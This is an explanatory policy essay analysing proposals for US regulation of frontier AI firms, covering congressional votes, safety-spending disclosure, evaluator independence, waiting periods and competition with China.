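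*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even voting together, they would need four more senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Trump opposes rules that might hinder the industry, and overriding his veto would take 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives. A law with real limits therefore needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes against him. Lau and colleagues think states may act first.

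Even a willing Congress would struggle to keep up with AI. Amodei complained in June that political institutions move far more slowly than the technology. In four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). A law that set a fixed perplexity score or amount of compute might be out of date before it took effect, so regulators would need the power to adjust the threshold.

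### Which problem does each measure solve?

The table matches each measure to the cause of underinvestment in safety and security that it addresses.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own safety policy | The firm abandons its plans later | The firm can amend the policy |
| White House Accord | Outsiders cannot see who is careful | No penalty for a bad audit |
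| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders cannot see who is careful | Rivals learn nothing if the findings stay secret |
| A common capability limit | Rivals get ahead | Secret training; progress after pretraining |
| Government power to block models | Others bear the harm; rivals get ahead | Testers may miss the danger |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | Rivals get ahead by automating research first | Larger steps; foreign firms |
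| Liability | Others bear the harm | Disasters that cost more than the firm owns |
| Disclosure of safety spending | Outsiders cannot see who is careful | The firm's own profit may still favour speed |

A common limit and a government veto address competitive pressure most effectively because they restrain a firm's rivals too. A binding rule also needs some form of inspection, so embedded evaluators are more useful alongside a legal limit than without one.

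### Should firms have to disclose what they spend on safety?

None of Amodei's five principles would by itself make a firm publish how it divides its resources. A disclosure rule could require every frontier firm to report the shares of compute, technical staff and money that go to safety and to security. Regulators would have to set a single method for counting work that serves more than one purpose, and an auditor would check the reported figures.

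The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shows how little outsiders can see. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies on 35 indicators in the December 2025 edition. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The graders relied on published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so they could judge whether a company had a safety policy and what it promised, but not whether its safety teams got the chips they asked for.

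If a firm published its total compute for capability research, a rival could also estimate how far behind it was, and in some race models this knowledge makes both firms less careful. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring firms to publish shares of their compute and report the totals only to regulators.

Disclosure might also spread without a law. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman's statement that Microsoft published its perplexity score in support of OpenAI's initiative, and he calls on Anthropic and Google to do the same. But Microsoft's score was close to that of a recent OpenAI model. A firm with an embarrassing score has less reason to volunteer it, which is the main argument for making disclosure compulsory.

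### Would the rules protect the leading firms?

Critics suspect that the leading firms want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. Testing, audits and secure facilities cost a small company almost as much as a large one. Scott Alexander estimated that testing one large model would cost $25 million, which is 0.2% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 but 8% of what MiniMax spent in the first nine months of that year. Anthropic also voluntarily does some of what it wants the law to require, so a new rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

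A law can exempt small companies by applying only to the most capable models or the largest training runs. That protects start-ups that build products on existing models, but not a company about to join the frontier, which would face the full cost just as it began to compete. The government could reduce that cost by paying for the tests.

The waiting period might even favour challengers. It applies to new frontier models, so a company that was behind could keep using its older ones without a wait, while the leader had to hold back its best. Anthropic relies heavily on Claude for its own research, so the wait would hurt it too. A rule against using AI to speed up AI research would be a strange choice if Amodei wanted only to hurt his competitors.

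HotAir makes a different accusation, that the evaluators would belong to a network of organisations and people with personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Its claim that Anthropic and its associates directly control all these institutions goes too far, since Amodei's outline also lets government agencies do the testing. But conflicts of interest are a serious concern in a field this small. A law could bar evaluators who hold shares in a firm or take its money, and let the regulator assign evaluators to firms. Anthropic's own arrangement, in which the company selects reviewers and its trust approves them, would not be independent enough for a legal requirement.

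Rivals' reactions offer little evidence that they see the plan as a shared advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Competitors may expect the plan to favour Anthropic, or they may simply not want a limit on their speed.

### Would they favour China?

The China objection applies much more to the waiting period than to risk reports or disclosure. If a firm builds two generations a year and can do nothing useful during a 60-to-90-day wait, it loses four to six months each year. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months, so at that rate the lead could disappear in one to three years. The true loss would be smaller, because firms would still do some work during the wait.

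Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by other means. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports adding three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to the annual defence bill. Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz believes it is larger than Amodei says.

The plan's export controls may become law first. Both parties have been pushing for tighter controls on chip exports in the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring also thought Congress might restrict exports before the new members arrive. Export controls take time to have an effect, because China can go on using the chips it already has. If Congress passed them a year or two before any speed limit, American firms would have a larger lead to draw on when the limit began.
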